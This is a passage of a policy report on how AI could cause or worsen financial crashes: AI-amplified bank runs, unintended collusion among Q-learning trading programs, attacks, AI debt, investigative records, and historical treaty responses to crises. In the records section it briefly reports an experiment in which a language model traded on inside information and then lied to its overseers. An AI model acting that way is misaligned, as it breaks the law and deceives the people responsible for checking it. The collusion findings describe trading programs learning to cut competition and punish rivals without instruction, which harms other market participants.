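Suppose staying costs half of what it can earn, so c/b is 0.5, and people get out in time with probability 0.6. The threshold is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30, with no AI investors, 0.40 if half the investors are AI, and 0.50 if all of them are. The table applies these thresholds to three banks of different strength.

| Share of AI investors | Threshold | Bank with strength 0.25 | Bank with strength 0.35 | Bank with strength 0.45 |
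|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | Fails | Survives | Survives |
| Half | 0.40 | Fails | Fails | Survives |
| All | 0.50 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If half the investors are AI, two of the banks fail. The weakest would have failed anyway, so AI made the difference only for the other, which has a strength of 0.35. Investigators would see the same rapid withdrawals at both banks and could tell the cases apart only by estimating how strong each bank had been before the run. In a real crisis, that estimate is usually contested.

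In the model, AI can affect runs through information as well as speed. If AI gives investors more precise information, the threshold does not move, but investors behave more alike, so nearly all of them stay invested above it and run below it. If they also rely heavily on the same public information, a run can start just because each expects the others to run. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will probably make ordinary days calmer and crises worse. Years of steady markets would therefore be poor evidence that AI was safe.

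The type of AI also matters, because an investigator who knew only that investors had used AI would not know which pattern of behaviour to expect. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studied AI investors that could withdraw money from a mutual fund. Programs that learned by trial and error withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. Language models' beliefs varied more, which made their behaviour harder to predict.

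Time-stamped withdrawal records would be the best evidence of an AI-driven run, especially if they showed that automated accounts withdrew first and people followed. But old weaknesses in the financial system could explain the same failure. Danielsson and Uthemann attribute all financial crises to heavy borrowing, the rush for safe assets under stress, and the difficulty of seeing who owes what. A run can also be fast without AI. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's customers ordered withdrawals of $42 billion in a single day using ordinary online banking.

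### Collusion that nobody arranged

AI traders may also learn to cooperate against everyone else. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several trading programs have access to an asset's true value. Each uses Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method in which the program keeps a score for each action and increasingly chooses the actions that have earned the most.

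Suppose the asset trades at $100 but is worth $110. If all the informed traders buy heavily, the price jumps towards $110 and they make little profit. If they all buy lightly, the price moves less and each earns more, at the expense of traders who know less. The programs learned to trade lightly, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

In markets with little random trading, where prices reflected information poorly, the programs learned to punish any one of them that traded heavily. When a large price move suggested that one had, they all traded aggressively, which cut everyone's profits. The threat of this response kept each program from trading heavily.

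In noisier or more efficient markets, the programs learned no such threat and still earned unusually high profits. Heavy trading in these markets can bring large gains or losses through luck alone. A program that lost money early from heavy trading often stopped trying it, so it never learned that the strategy was profitable on average. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

Both kinds of collusion make prices less accurate and make it harder to trade without moving them. Neither is a crash in itself, but either could make a later shock more damaging. To blame AI for a crash, investigators would have to show that the collusion existed and that it had made the fall worse.

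*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes a test for shop pricing algorithms that punish rivals for cutting prices. Researchers force one program to cut its price and watch whether the others retaliate. Regulators could try something similar on working copies of trading programs, but the test would miss programs that trade lightly because of what they failed to learn, since those do not retaliate. Searching emails for a plot would find neither kind of program. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) observes that a review of intent cannot detect coordination that nobody instructed.

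Some critics doubt that collusion is the right word. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, published in August 2025, the columnist Aaron Brown asks how there can be a secret agreement when Dou and colleagues say there was no agreement, communication or intent. Caution is also normal, since any trader with valuable information has reason to buy slowly. An investigator would have to estimate how cautious traders would have been in a competitive market, then show that the programs were more cautious. Dou and colleagues gave all their programs the same algorithm and settings, and they present the work as a proof of concept.

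### Attacks and failed suppliers

The failure of a shared supplier would probably be the easiest of these events to trace. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks and airlines, and the company identified the bad file within hours. If a new version of a popular AI model began to reject valid payments, banks could check whether the errors started with the update and stopped when they restored the old version. Investigators would still have to rule out a fault in the cloud service or the banks' own software.

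Cyberattacks are harder to trace to AI because finding the attacker does not establish what part AI played. A bank's logs may show how someone got in and what they changed, but not necessarily whether a person or a model found the weakness. Unusual speed, or hundreds of different attacks at once, would suggest AI without proving it, since a large team of skilled people could also have spent months preparing the attacks.

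The most direct evidence would be the attacker's exchanges with a model, which a company that runs a commercial model may have kept. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and an attacker who runs one on private computers leaves no such record with an AI company. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) lists the growing sophistication of open-weight models and AI agents among its reasons for treating cyber risk as a more prominent threat to financial stability.

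Danielsson and Uthemann worry that a hostile state could use AI to attack another country's financial system and plausibly deny it. In that case, evidence of AI's involvement might come from intelligence agencies, which are often reluctant to publish what they know. Other governments would have to decide whether to trust the agencies.

### Debts that AI revenue cannot repay

A crash could also start with the debt that funds AI. A developer that borrowed $40 billion for data centres at 8 per cent would owe $3.2 billion a year in interest. If the centres earned $2 billion a year after running costs, the developer would have to keep borrowing more to cover the shortfall, and it would default once lenders refused. If a bank with $20 billion of capital had lent $5 billion to each of three such companies and recovered 40 per cent, it would lose $9 billion, nearly half its capital, and would cut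 lending to other customers.

Investigators could document much of this from accounts and loan contracts. They would look for losses that began with AI borrowers and then spread to lenders with large loans to them. The work could still be slow because AI financing is, according to the Bank of England, increasingly "complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a developer that spends the money on the chip maker's products. A fall in demand for AI would then reduce both the chip maker's sales and the value of its investment.

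Other causes would be present too. The Bank of England's report also discusses higher energy prices, rising government borrowing costs and heavily indebted hedge funds. A developer might default because interest rates had risen, even if its revenue had grown roughly as planned. Investigators could check whether borrowers outside AI with similar debts had also failed.

Even a clear finding would provide little evidence about how AI systems behave. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, and many later collapsed because of that borrowing and, in some cases, fraudulent accounts, not because of the cable. An AI debt crisis would similarly point towards rules on lending and disclosure.

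### The records investigators would need

In October 2025 the FSB told the G20 that authorities were still at an "early stage" in tracking the risks of AI in finance. Many had tried to collect more data but still had significant gaps in their understanding, according to The Star's *AI's growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up*. Different parties hold the records that would be most useful for tracing a crash.

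| Record | Who is likely to hold it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and trades | Exchanges, brokers and regulators | Who sold, and in what order |
| Model version and settings | Trading firms and AI companies | Whether the sellers used the same model |
| Instructions, news and data given to the model | Trading firms, their customers and AI companies | Whether the sellers reacted to the same item |
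| An attacker's exchanges with a model | An AI company, or only the attacker | Whether AI helped to plan the attack |
| Loan contracts and revenue | Borrowers, banks and private lenders | Whether AI debts caused the first losses |

Regulators' best records are of orders and trades. But the US consolidated audit trail was not designed to record what an AI agent read before placing an order. EU rules go a little further by requiring firms to identify the algorithm responsible for a trade, though this does not show whether two firms' algorithms rely on the same language model.

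Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, explain that the financial system records almost every transaction and decision, and that authorities can later demand nearly all of this data from financial institutions. But most of it stays inside each firm, and legal limits can stop agencies from sharing what they collect, sometimes even within one central bank. In 2008 nobody had an overview of the market for structured credit (securities built from bundles of loans). Regulators usually learn which data mattered only after a crisis.

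Danielsson and Uthemann propose a registry in which financial institutions would list every AI system they use for critical functions. After a crash, investigators could use it to identify which systems to examine. The registry would not record what each system read and did on the day of the crash, which would require the kind of logs Foster and Sherman asked the SEC about.

Even complete logs might not allow an exact replay. Language models normally choose words partly at random, and AI companies update or withdraw old versions. Saxena and colleagues could fix the randomness in the open models they tested, but OpenAI promised only that answers would be mostly repeatable, and Google's service offered no way to fix the randomness. Investigators would have to run a preserved copy many times and estimate how often it sold.

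A model's orders and inputs are better evidence of whether it caused a crash than its own later explanation, which could be false. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment in which a language model traded illegally on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers.

Some of the records would also be abroad. If a London bank's AI agent ran on an American model and its selling hurt investors in Tokyo, Japanese investigators would need help from Britain and the United States. Securities regulators have exchanged evidence under a non-binding IOSCO arrangement since 2002. It mainly concerns trading, bank and brokerage records, and it is less clear whether it covers an AI company's logs.

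How much proof a government needs that AI caused a crash depends on what it wants to do. It can halt trading on its own exchanges without any. If it asked the United States or China to restrict their AI companies, it would have to persuade a sceptical partner, and those companies might hold the best evidence.

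## When financial crises have produced treaties

Governments have rarely agreed to binding international rules after a financial crisis, but they have done so more than once. The table gives the main international result of each of seven crises and the time from the start of the crisis to the agreement.

| Crisis | International result | Legal form | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Depression, from 1929 | Bretton Woods agreements, 1944 | Treaties | 15 |
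| Failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, 1974 | Basel Committee, 1974 | Committee without legal powers | Under 1 |
| Latin American debt crisis, 1982 | First Basel accord, 1988 | Non-binding standard | 6 |
| Asian crisis, 1997 | Financial Stability Forum, 1999 | Informal forum | Under 2 |
| Global financial crisis, 2008 | Basel III, 2010 | Non-binding standard | 2 |
| Euro crisis, from 2009 | European Stability Mechanism treaty and Fiscal Compact, 2012 | Treaties | Over 2 |
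| Crypto failures, 2022 | FSB recommendations, 2023 | Non-binding recommendations | 1 |

Soft law was not always faster than treaties. The first Basel accord took six years even though it was not legally binding, while European governments signed two treaties within two and a half years of the start of the Greek debt crisis.

### Committees and standards

German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, on the afternoon of 26 June 1974. Other banks had paid it German marks that day in exchange for dollars, but it was still morning in New York, and the dollar payments stopped. By the end of the year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich countries had set up the Basel Committee, which meets at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the committee's first paper, from 1975, divided responsibility for supervising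 a bank's foreign branches between the home country and the host. Supervisors could follow it just by changing how they worked.

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debts, and other Latin American countries soon had the same trouble. Large Western banks had lent the region so much that they had too little capital to absorb the possible losses. The Basel Committee's members wanted to rebuild that capital, but any country that acted alone would have put its own banks at a disadvantage. In 1988 they agreed that banks must hold capital of at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Virtually every country with internationally active banks eventually adopted this standard without a treaty, so one would probably have added little.

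The Asian crisis had a slower result that the table leaves out. Many Asian governments resented the conditions that came with IMF loans, and from 2000 they built their own emergency lending network, which included China and Japan. In 2014 they signed a treaty that turned the office monitoring this network into an international organisation. The treaty took effect in 2016, almost nineteen years after the crisis began.

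### Bretton Woods

In July 1944 delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and agreed on the treaties that founded the IMF and the World Bank. The IMF's treaty required each member to declare a value for its currency in gold or dollars, keep market rates within 1 per cent of that value, and obtain the IMF's consent before moving the value more than 10 per cent from its initial level. In return, a member that ran short of foreign currency could borrow from a common pool. The treaty took effect in December 1945, once 29 countries had ratified it.

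The Depression alone had not brought this about. Governments met in London in June 1933 to agree on a joint response. Gresham College's *The Great Depression and ‘Embedded Liberalism’* identifies this as the low point of the slump. More than 20 per cent of American workers were unemployed, and US output was 26.6 per cent below its 1929 peak. France and other European countries proposed to stabilise currencies on the gold standard. According to the reference article *World Economic Conference*, President Franklin Roosevelt refused because he feared losing policy options if the Depression got worse. The meeting ended without a major agreement.

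In 1933 all the major economies were suffering at once, and this made cooperation harder because a leader facing mass unemployment did not want other governments to have a say in the remedy. Wilkinson and colleagues, by contrast, consider shared suffering one of the best conditions for cooperation.

The Depression did lead to binding agreements between pairs of countries. In 1934 Congress allowed Roosevelt to negotiate tariff cuts, and by 1945 the United States had concluded 29 such deals, which lowered its tariffs by around 45 per cent, according to *London Economic Conference of 1933*. On exchange rates, the United States, Britain and France reached only an informal understanding in 1936 to cooperate.

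Eight years later, the war had changed what the United States wanted and what it could get. Ikenberry (1993), in *The Political Origins of Bretton Woods*, contrasts two of Roosevelt's statements. In 1933 he said that a nation's sound domestic economy was a "greater factor in its well-being than the price of its currency". In 1944 he called each country's economic health "a proper matter of concern to all its neighbors". American planners had come to believe that the Depression had helped to cause the war. According to James (2024), in *Moving to Complexity*, they reasoned that economic collapse had radicalised politics and split the world into hostile blocs, so peace required prosperity.

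The United States also emerged from the war far stronger than any other country. Ikenberry thinks this largely explains why the post-war economy was open, since Britain could have kept its separate trading bloc only at great cost. But American power does not explain the details, because several different designs would have suited an open economy.

Ikenberry attributes those details to a group of British and American economists led by John Maynard Keynes and Harry Dexter White. The first talks, on trade, reached deadlock. The US State Department wanted free trade, while the British cabinet wanted to protect full employment and was reluctant to give up preferential trade within the empire. Officials from the two treasuries then moved the talks to money, where the economists mostly agreed. They wanted stable currencies that people could exchange freely, a fund to help countries through temporary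 shortages, and enough freedom for governments to fight unemployment at home. Each aim came from the experience of the 1920s and 1930s, when governments had tried both the gold standard and competitive devaluation, with bad results.

The peace conference of 1919 is a rough comparison. It also followed a world war from which the United States emerged strong, but it created no monetary institution. Boughton, in *10 Events That Shaped the IMF*, reports that the delegates at Bretton Woods were anxious not to repeat its failings. Neither a war without a preceding depression nor a depression without a war had produced a monetary treaty. These two cases fit Ikenberry's account, though they are too few to settle the matter. In his account, economists drew the content of the treaty from the Depression, and the war gave one country the power to get it signed.

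Even then, governments took a long time to do what they had promised. Hamilton (2024), in *What Is Bretton Woods?*, explains that historians disagree about when the Bretton Woods system operated. According to the first major study, it was dead by 1949. A leading scholar today thinks it began only in the late 1950s, when Western European countries let people convert their currencies to pay for trade, as the treaty required. In 1971 the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold, and by 1973 the main currencies were floating, which the treaty did not allow. Members amended the treaty in 1978 to permit floating. The weak duty to "endeavor" in the IMF's Article IV dates from that amendment.

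### Two treaties for the euro

In October 2009 a new Greek government revealed that the country's budget deficit was far larger than the previous government had reported. Investors began to demand higher interest from Greece and then from other indebted euro countries. In May 2010 the euro governments set up a temporary rescue fund backed by their guarantees. A permanent fund, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), later replaced it. The ESM's members signed its final treaty on 2 February 2012, and it took effect on 27 September, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

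A fund of this kind could hardly have worked without binding law. The governments agreed to pay in €80 billion and to provide another €620 billion on demand, so that the ESM could borrow cheaply and lend up to €500 billion. Investors would accept low interest on its bonds only if they were sure the €620 billion would arrive when needed, so the negotiators made calls for this money almost automatic. Under the *Treaty Establishing the European Stability Mechanism* (2012), a member that fails to pay loses its votes until it does, and disputes between members can go to the EU's Court of Justice. The treaty is hard law on the three scales of Abbott and colleagues.

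A rescue fund also faced a legal obstacle, because the EU's founding treaties forbid a member state to take on another's debts. Opponents had already challenged the first rescues in the German courts. EU leaders responded with a short treaty amendment that allowed a rescue fund under strict conditions. They then created the fund by a separate treaty among the euro countries because, according to the ESM's own history of the crisis, a new EU institution would have taken much longer and national parliaments wanted control of the money. A European Commission official wrote the first draft in two days, working from the statutes of existing international lenders.

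The speed had a drawback. Finance ministers signed a first version of the treaty in July 2011 but had to revise it before it could be used. Passages that linked a rescue to losses for private lenders had alarmed investors, and the second version omitted most of those passages.

The second treaty, the Fiscal Compact, limited government borrowing. Each party promised to keep its budget in balance or surplus, which for most countries meant a deficit of no more than 0.5 per cent of national output after adjusting for the business cycle. The parties also had to write an automatic correction mechanism into national law, preferably in the constitution.

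Germany wanted this treaty much more than anyone else. Schoeller, Guidi and Karagiannis (2017), in *Explaining Informal Policy-Making Patterns in the Eurozone Crisis*, interviewed officials in Brussels and Berlin to learn how it succeeded. Germany first won over France, which had preferred shared borrowing, by agreeing to regular summits of euro leaders. In December 2011 the two governments met in Paris and sent the president of the European Council a joint letter containing the main elements of the later treaty, some in identical words. When Britain refused to change the EU's own treaties, Germany pushed for an agreement outside them. Twenty-five of the EU's 27 members signed it on 2 March 2012, less than three months after the summit that approved the idea.

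EU legislation could have achieved most of what the Compact did, and the Commission objected to the Compact's form rather than its substance. According to Schoeller and colleagues, Germany and some other governments thought the Commission had been too lenient and trusted national law more. They had some reason to doubt the EU's earlier budget rules, though ESM's *Defending a symbol* notes that Germany and France themselves led the effort to avoid sanctions under those rules in 2003.

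Rescue money was the creditors' main leverage. From March 2013, a country could receive a new ESM programme only if it had ratified the Fiscal Compact. Votes in the ESM are proportional to capital contributions, and Germany's share of roughly a quarter lets it block a loan by itself. Smaller creditors also set terms. The ESM's *Meeting at the opera* describes how Finland added a condition for joining future rescues after a eurosceptic party won 19 per cent of the vote.

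Debtor countries accepted because they had no tolerable way to leave the shared currency. A country with its own currency can devalue it to make its exports cheaper, but a euro member could not, and EU law had no procedure for leaving the euro without also leaving the EU. Depositors who suspected that their savings might be converted into a weaker currency would have emptied the banks before the country could leave. Creditor countries could not easily abandon the debtors either, because their own banks had lent them money. In a passage that Borger quotes, Wolfgang Schäuble, then Germany's finance minister, argued that all euro members have to bear the consequences when one follows the wrong policy.

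Both sides therefore preferred a deal to a break-up but wanted the other to pay for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a break-up would cost the creditors €100 billion and the debtors €300 billion:

| Outcome | Cost to creditors | Cost to debtors |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue on the creditors' terms | €20 billion | €80 billion |
| Rescue on the debtors' terms | €60 billion | €40 billion |
| Break-up | €100 billion | €300 billion |

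Either rescue is better for both sides than a break-up. Each side could save €40 billion by holding out for its own terms, but the creditors would risk an extra €40 billion and the debtors an extra €220 billion, so the debtors are more likely to give in.

The treaties' role in ending the crisis is less clear. Schoeller and colleagues think the European Central Bank president's July 2012 promise to do "whatever it takes" probably did more to calm investors. They add that the bank probably could not have acted as it did without the governments' commitment to budget discipline. The Compact's enforcement is also weaker than its legal form suggests, because only a government, not the Commission, can take another government to court under it.

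### The crypto failures of 2022

TerraUSD was a stablecoin, a crypto-asset meant to keep a constant value, in this case $1. Anyone could exchange one TerraUSD for $1 worth of new units of a sister token, Luna. When Luna traded at $80, the issuer's software created an eightieth of a Luna for each TerraUSD exchanged. In May 2022, holders lost confidence and rushed to exchange their TerraUSD, and the new Luna this created pushed Luna's price down. At 80 cents, the software had to create 1.25 Luna for each TerraUSD, a hundred times as many, which pushed the price down further. Within days both were nearly worthless, and holders had lost about $40 billion.

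Several crypto lenders failed over the following months. In November the exchange FTX, based in the Bahamas, went bankrupt with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. Software had driven the collapse of TerraUSD, while FTX failed largely through fraud. The two collapses are the closest precedent for a crash in which a new technology plays a major part, but a mild one, because most of the losses stayed within crypto markets.

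In July 2023 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published two sets of recommendations, one for crypto-asset businesses in general and one for stablecoins that people might use in many countries. Both followed the principle that the same activity with the same risk should face the same regulation. The *Thematic Review on FSB Global Regulatory Framework for Crypto-asset Activities* (2025) assessed how far the FSB's members and some volunteers had got in implementing them.

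| Stage in August 2025 | Crypto-asset businesses | Global stablecoins |
|---|---|---|
| No framework | 6 | 11 |
| Partial rules | 3 | 3 |
| Plans under public discussion | 4 | 6 |
| Framework proposed | 4 | 4 |
| Framework final | 11 | 5 |

China and Saudi Arabia appear in the first row because they prohibit crypto-asset activities, so not every country in that row had ignored the problem. The United States had passed a stablecoin statute that July, but regulators still had to write the detailed rules, and the FSB did not yet count the US framework as final.

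Many countries' crypto rules did not fully cover borrowing, lending and trading with borrowed money, even though crypto lenders had been among the main casualties of 2022. The new stablecoin frameworks often had weak requirements for capital buffers and for plans to wind up a failed issuer. Authorities helped one another with licensing and enforcement but rarely with monitoring risks to the financial system, and secrecy and privacy laws could prevent them from sharing information.

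Meanwhile, the crypto-asset market had recovered. It was worth about $4 trillion in early August 2025, almost twice as much as a year before, and the FSB attributed much of the growth to more permissive regulation. Governments competing for this business had little reason to bind themselves to strict common rules.

The EU passed a binding law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA), which applies directly in all 27 member states. A crypto business needs a licence, which it can use throughout the EU. The issuer of a stablecoin tied to one currency must hold reserves and redeem the coin at face value on request, which excludes a design like TerraUSD's. The stablecoin rules have applied since June 2024 and most of the others since December 2024.

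But the failures of 2022 did not cause the EU to write MiCA. The Commission proposed it in September 2020, after Facebook announced plans for its own currency, and negotiators reached a deal in June 2022, a few weeks after TerraUSD collapsed and months before FTX did. TerraUSD's collapse may have helped them finish. MiCA also left crypto lending largely outside its scope, so in practice the binding rules and the non-binding recommendations share a gap.

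This mostly supports those who expect soft law and domestic fixes. The EU already had a legislature, as it did for its rules on trading algorithms, and this time a text was nearly ready. Countries without a common legislature received recommendations, and fewer than half of those the FSB counted had final rules for crypto-asset businesses three years after the crash.

### Tax agreements after 2008

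The 2008 crisis led to binding international rules on tax, but not on banking. Governments had spent heavily on bank rescues and wanted revenue, and the voters paying for those rescues had little patience with people who hid money in banks. At the London summit in April 2009, G20 leaders declared that the era of banking secrecy was over and threatened sanctions against uncooperative tax havens.

A tax haven could get off the list of offenders by signing twelve agreements to share information on request. Havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, including some with one another. These agreements were binding but weak, because a tax authority usually had to name a suspect before it could ask for records. The economists Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman later found that most tax evaders did not react, and that those who did tended to move their money to havens without an agreement.

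The United States had a more effective threat. Under a 2010 law, foreign banks that failed to report their American customers faced a 30 per cent tax on certain payments from the United States. Few international banks could afford that, and more than a hundred governments made agreements with Washington so that their banks could comply. Once banks had built the reporting systems, other countries asked for the same data. In October 2014, 51 jurisdictions signed an agreement to exchange information about foreigners' bank accounts automatically every year, and the first exchanges took place in 2017.

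The automatic exchange agreement builds on an existing tax convention from 1988, which governments amended in 2010 and opened to every country in 2011. The United States never joined the automatic exchange, although its own law had made the exchange possible.

Dozens of governments have since committed to exchange data on people's crypto holdings from 2027, under an agreement built on the same convention. They will be legally required to help one another tax crypto, but the FSB's rules to prevent a crypto crash remain voluntary.

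### What separates the treaty cases

Any pattern in this record rests on very few cases. Two of the seven crises in the first table led to a multilateral treaty on the financial problem itself. Even in a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 71 per cent. These seven are well-known crises, and several are well known because they produced an institution. Adding the 1987 crash would lower the rate, and counting the 2014 Asian treaty would raise it. The cases also influenced one another, since once the Basel Committee existed, a Basel standard was the obvious answer to later banking crises. Chatham House's three case studies have the same limitation, as they were selected partly because the responses differed. These studies can show how a crisis leads to new rules but not how often.

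Severity does not distinguish the financial crises that produced treaties from those that did not. The Depression at its worst led to a failed conference, and the 2008 crash led to no banking treaty. Three other features distinguish them better.

| Agreement | What it had to deliver | Who set the terms | Why others accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bretton Woods | Loans from a common pool | Mainly the United States | Britain and Europe needed American support |
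| Euro treaties | Up to €500 billion in rescue loans | Germany and other creditors | Leaving the euro would have cost more |
| Tax agreements | Private bank records | The G20, above all the United States | Sanctions or a US tax on their banks |

The most useful guide to whether a crisis produced a treaty is probably what the agreement had to deliver. A supervisor can raise capital requirements at home without a treaty obliging others to do the same. But a fund needs enforceable promises to pay, and a bank needs a legal basis for handing a customer's records to a foreign state. The Asian lending network also fits this pattern. The 1930s trade deals are a partial exception because tariffs involve neither a fund nor private records, but each side still wanted a remedy if the other broke its promise.

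Power also mattered, and the strongest country could exempt itself from the rules it promoted. The United States obtained bank data from much of the world without joining the system of automatic exchange.

By this measure, demand for a treaty would depend heavily on the kind of AI-driven crash. After a selling spiral on an exchange, governments would need nothing from one another that their own regulators could not provide. Investigators who needed an AI company's logs from abroad would face much the same problem as the tax authorities did in 2009, and a binding agreement on access to records could solve it. If a collapse in AI debt left several countries unable to rescue their banks, they might sign a treaty to obtain loans, and the lenders could demand rules on AI in return. Those rules would bind the borrowers first, and the United States and China would more likely be lenders than borrowers.

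## Whether the major powers would act together

International AI rules adopted after a crash would achieve little if the United States and China ignored them, because companies in those two countries build most of the leading models. Both governments send officials to the FSB, but each also sees AI as a contest with the other. Research on earlier financial rules gives some idea of whether cooperation or rivalry would prevail, and the events of 2026 allow a first, rather weak test.

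### When other countries copy a dominant regulator

*The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons 2001) starts with a dominant financial centre, usually the United States, that changes its rules for domestic reasons. What happens elsewhere then depends on whether other countries gain by copying the change or by refusing to, and on how much their refusal would hurt the dominant centre.

| | Refusal hurts the dominant centre | Refusal hardly hurts it |
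|---|---|---|
| **Others gain by copying** | Markets spread the rule, and an international body offers technical help (bank capital) | Markets spread the rule with little help (accounting standards) |
| **Others gain by refusing** | The dominant centre applies pressure, often through an international body (money laundering) | A common rule is unlikely |

The first Basel accord grew out of an agreement between the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England on how to define bank capital. By some accounts, Japan, Germany and France accepted the Anglo-American approach because they feared their banks would otherwise fall short of the standards in New York and London. By 1994 all 129 countries in one survey had capital requirements, and 92 per cent used a method like Basel's. Other banks saw a bank from a country without such rules as riskier, so regulators helped their own banks by adopting the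 rules.

Money laundering gives countries the opposite incentive. A country that asks depositors few questions attracts money that others turn away, and it can charge more as its competitors drop out. In 1986 only the United States had made laundering a crime. Congress later let the president cut uncooperative foreign banks off from the US payment clearing system, but the threat had little effect, partly because the Treasury opposed it and officials feared retaliation against American banks. In 1989 rich countries set up the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews its members' laws and can urge banks to avoid a country. Turkey changed its laws under this pressure. Progress elsewhere was slow, and in 2001 laundering was still legal in much of Asia.

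Rules for AI in finance could follow either pattern. A bank that tests its AI agents and keeps a backup for its main AI supplier is a safer partner for other banks. A US rule requiring both might therefore spread as capital rules did, if outsiders could see which banks complied. Limits on releasing powerful models look more like the money-laundering case. If the United States stopped its companies from selling a model that could be used to break into banks, a foreign company with a similar model would gain customers, and attackers could use that model against American banks.

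Simmons's framework would then predict political pressure and a body to monitor compliance. But pressure that worked on Turkey might not work on China. The framework assumes that one or two countries dominate, as the United States and Britain did in finance, where about 85 per cent of currency trades involved the dollar. No country dominates AI to the same degree, and if the United States threatened to cut Chinese banks off from dollars, China could retaliate. The framework also assumes that the United States adopts a rule first, so if the US government does not want one, other countries have nothing to copy.

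Copying foreign rules has a drawback for weaker countries. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020), a study of eleven countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, found that regulators adopted complex banking standards partly for political reasons, although most of their banks were small and served the home market. An American rule on AI in banks might similarly spread to countries that had no part in writing it.

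### Agreement among the largest economies

Daniel Drezner, whose later book praised the response to the 2008 crisis, set a stricter condition in *All Politics Is Global*. In a 2007 Cato Unbound essay summarising the book, Drezner calls agreement among the great powers "a necessary and sufficient condition" for effective global rules. A great power here is a government that regulates a very large market, which in 2007 meant the United States and the European Union. They agree when the benefits of a common rule exceed their adjustment costs, the burden on their companies and voters of changing existing practice.

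After the financial crises of the 1990s, both powers wanted stricter financial standards. Many developing countries faced higher adjustment costs and could have obstructed the standards in larger organisations. The two powers therefore worked mainly through small clubs such as the Financial Stability Forum, the FSB's predecessor.

The United States and the EU promoted rival standards for genetically modified food because farmers, biotechnology companies and consumers had too much at stake to change course. The rest of the world split between the two standards. The United States led the world in producing these crops but could not change European rules, and its lead in AI might not let it set other countries' rules either.

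A reply in Cato Unbound (2007) objected that China and India would have to become decision-makers in global regulation. Both joined the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009. Their membership made the FSB more representative but also gave China a voice in a body that decides by consensus.

Later events suggest that Drezner's condition, agreement among the large economies, is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. These economies agreed on the last part of Basel III in 2017, but the United States still had no final rule eight years later. Drezner could answer that the agreement was only apparent because American banks had never accepted the package, though this would make the theory hard to test. The automatic exchange of bank data went ahead without full agreement, since the United States did not join. But American law had forced banks to build the reporting systems, so the case hardly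 shows that other countries can act against Washington's wishes.

In July 2025 the FSB shelved new work on climate policy after the United States objected and other members disagreed among themselves, according to Regulation Asia's *Financial Stability Board*. It would probably also shelve an AI standard that the United States disliked, and China could block one too.

### A shared crash and an American one

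Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States expects to lose $400 billion in future AI-driven crashes and China expects to lose $300 billion. A joint rule would prevent a tenth of each country's losses, beyond what domestic rules could prevent, but it would cost each country's companies $25 billion. In a second case, China expects to lose only $50 billion and the other figures stay the same.

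| Case | Country | Losses prevented | Cost of the rule | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurt | United States | $40 billion | $25 billion | Gain of $15 billion |
| Both hurt | China | $30 billion | $25 billion | Gain of $5 billion |
| Mainly the United States hurt | United States | $40 billion | $25 billion | Gain of $15 billion |
| Mainly the United States hurt | China | $5 billion | $25 billion | Loss of $20 billion |

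In the first case both governments have a reason to sign. In the second, China would want at least $20 billion in compensation, but the United States would gain only $15 billion from the rule, so no payment could satisfy both. Drezner expected such cases to be common. A follow-up essay in Cato Unbound (2007) describes problems where adjustment costs are so high that everyone is better off not cooperating.

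Compensation could work if the rule cost China less. If it cost $15 billion, China's net loss would be $10 billion, and a payment worth $12 billion would leave both countries better off. The payment might be looser American limits on chip exports. But rivalry increases the compensation China would need. If Chinese leaders believed that a limit on new models would preserve the American lead, they would count that as a further loss, however badly the crash had hurt Chinese banks.

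A crash that started and ended in American markets would also give the United States little reason to seek an agreement because, in Simmons's terms, other countries' rules would not have harmed it. The US government could change its own trading halts or lending rules, as it did after 1987 and 2010. It would have more reason to press China for a rule if attackers had used a Chinese model, but China might then see the rule as punishment.

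China could not count on escaping an American crash. According to Regulation Tomorrow's (2026) summary, Bailey's August letter to the G20 drew attention to the stakes that AI companies and large cloud providers hold in one another, which could carry a shock across markets and countries. China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, told the FSB in November that emerging economies' financial systems had held up well but were more exposed to shocks from abroad (每日经济新闻, *财政部副部长廖岷出席金融稳定理事会全体会议*, 2026). China was worried about foreign shocks, but the protection Liao described in the same speech was domestic. He said that China had added capital to its large state-owned financial institutions in advance.

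### A deregulatory presidency

The country that holds the G20 presidency shapes the group's agenda and asks the FSB for reports. The United States took over the presidency for 2026, and Marc Jones of Reuters (2025) described its government as "keen on easing regulations". The FSB made regulatory and supervisory "modernisation" one of the priorities in its work programme for the year.

In October the FSB published draft principles for making its members' regulation "more effective, efficient, risk-focused and forward-looking", as quoted by Basar. A government could cite them to justify removing duplicate paperwork, but also to justify weakening a safeguard.

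Simmons's framework covers deregulation as well as new rules. When the dominant centre loosens a rule, other countries may gain by following. The EU and Britain had already delayed parts of Basel III, partly because the United States had not acted. Bailey acknowledged the wider difficulty in a March foreword to the FSB (2026) annual report for 2025, writing, "Multilateralism is being tested."

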